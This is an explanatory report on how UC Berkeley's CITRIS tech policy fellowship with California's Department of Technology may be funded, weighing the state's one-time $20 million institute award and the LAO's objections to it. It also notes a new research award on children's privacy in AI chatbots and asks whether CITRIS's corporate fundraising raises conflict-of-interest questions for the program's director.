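In *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025), the governor's office also presented the program as the state's own, writing that the Department of Technology had launched fellowships with CITRIS and with an ethics center at Stanford. The announcement named UC Berkeley, but not CITRIS, as a partner in a new effort to modernize government services. It also introduced a council of outside experts whose only Berkeley member was Deirdre Mulligan, a professor in the School of Information. CITRIS is one of several university groups that advise or help the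 state on technology, and the fellowship is the only part of the December plans that the governor's office credited to it.

The relationship has since become closer. CITRIS announced that Chris Given, who heads the Department of Technology, the agency that hosts the students CITRIS sends, joined its advisory board in 2026. The board advises the whole institute, so membership carries no formal say over the tech policy program.

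### Did the one-time $20 million pay for it?

CITRIS wrote in its account of the showcase that "funding from the Governor's budget several years ago" had created the fellowship, but it did not name the appropriation. The most likely source is the one-time $20 million that the state gave to the four California Institutes for Science and Innovation in its 2021–22 budget.

The fellowships fit the purpose and timing of the state's $20 million award. CITRIS said in *California Awards $20 Million to Institutes for Science and Innovation* that the money would pay for stipends, fellowships and internships, and that students could explore careers in government as well as in industry. CITRIS's planned share was about $1 million a year for five years, according to the LAO. Five budget years from July 2021 end in June 2026, one month after the first fellows finished.

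CITRIS's preliminary plan for its share also leaves room for a program of about this size. CITRIS wanted to give 25 to 30 research teams $25,000 each in state money every year and spend $150,000 a year on administration. That would leave $100,000 to $225,000 of the yearly $1 million for up to 30 individual students, or about $3,300 to $7,500 each if all 30 places were filled. The Responsible Technology Fellows earned about $5,000.

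The $20 million is the most likely source of the fellowship's funding, but CITRIS has not confirmed this, and there are reasons to doubt it. The governor originally proposed connecting students with private employers, and CITRIS's plan described the individual placements as industry experiences. More than four years passed between the award and the first fellows, and CITRIS had a workforce program running by mid-2022 that probably used much of the money. The state could also have paid for the fellowship through a separate appropriation.

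If it was the source, then the LAO's objections from March 2021 are relevant to the fellowship. The LAO made three main criticisms of the proposal:

1. It would help a small number of students in a narrow set of fields, so it would do little for the state's students or its economy.
2. The institutes' plans differed so much that they seemed to reflect local priorities instead of a statewide judgment about which students and activities mattered most.
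3. The governor's administration had not assessed where the state lacked educational programs or workers, or what employers needed.

It was also unclear how the award would fit with a separate $250 million workforce proposal the governor had promised. The LAO advised the legislature to reject the $20 million unless the administration could justify it better, but the legislature approved the money.

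The first objection still seems right. A part-time job for a few months is good for the student who gets it, but it can't do much for the workforce of a state the size of California. The third objection is weaker here, because a state department interviewed the students and gave them work, which is at least some evidence of demand. Mentors praised the fellows at the showcase, as one would expect at such an event. CITRIS has not published the data needed for a proper evaluation, such as how many fellows finished or later took government jobs.

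At the showcase, Crittenden thanked state officials and said CITRIS hoped "to secure additional support" so the program could keep growing. CITRIS's *Policy* shows that on October 28, 2026, CITRIS invited applications for 2026–27, again from undergraduates and graduate students on the four campuses. It isn't clear who is paying for the second group or whether the terms are the same.

One possible source of funding is the $9.9 million in the 2026–27 budget that the state let the four institutes carry over from an earlier year. Some of that could be left over from the $20 million, but this is a guess based on the original five years ending just as the new budget began. If so, the fellowship has more time but still no permanent funding.

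### A research award and a search for corporate money

In 2026 the UC Noyce Initiative, which funds research on several UC campuses, chose the project "Children's Privacy in AI Chatbots" for an award. According to CITRIS, Crittenden is a co-principal investigator on the project, in which researchers at Berkeley, Davis and Irvine will study the risks of AI systems that young people use.

The $3.4 million in CITRIS's announcement is for the whole award cycle, which also covers other work on cybersecurity and computational health. CITRIS did not say how much the chatbot project would receive. Three campuses will share that money, and CITRIS did not say whether any of it would go to the tech policy program. The subject suits the program, though, and the grant makes its director formally responsible for a sponsored project, whereas the 2018 director was supposed to work under a principal investigator.

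CITRIS is seeking much larger sums from companies. In early 2026 it advertised for a director of corporate relations who would raise $3 million to $5 million a year, mostly through gifts of $100,000 to $1 million. This target is for all of CITRIS, across its four campuses, and CITRIS set no share for tech policy. The target is close to what the state contributes each year to the core funding of all four institutes together.

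The target looks somewhat less firm in the full posting, UC Berkeley's *Director of Corporate Relations* (2026), which gives the new director up to two years to reach it, with a portfolio of 20 to 30 companies. But the contract lasts only 18 months unless the university extends it. At least a fifth of the money each year has to come from new sources. CITRIS already had someone with the same title around the time of the search, so it was probably replacing a fundraiser, not adding one.

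None of this shows that a technology company pays for the tech policy program now. But according to the posting, the fundraiser will work with CITRIS's leaders, including Crittenden, on a plan for industry partnerships. As long as Crittenden holds both posts, the same person will help seek partnerships with technology companies and direct research on how the government should regulate them. In November 2026, CITRIS also began a $25 million fundraising campaign at an event on entrepreneurship, and it has not announced that any of that money will go to tech policy either.
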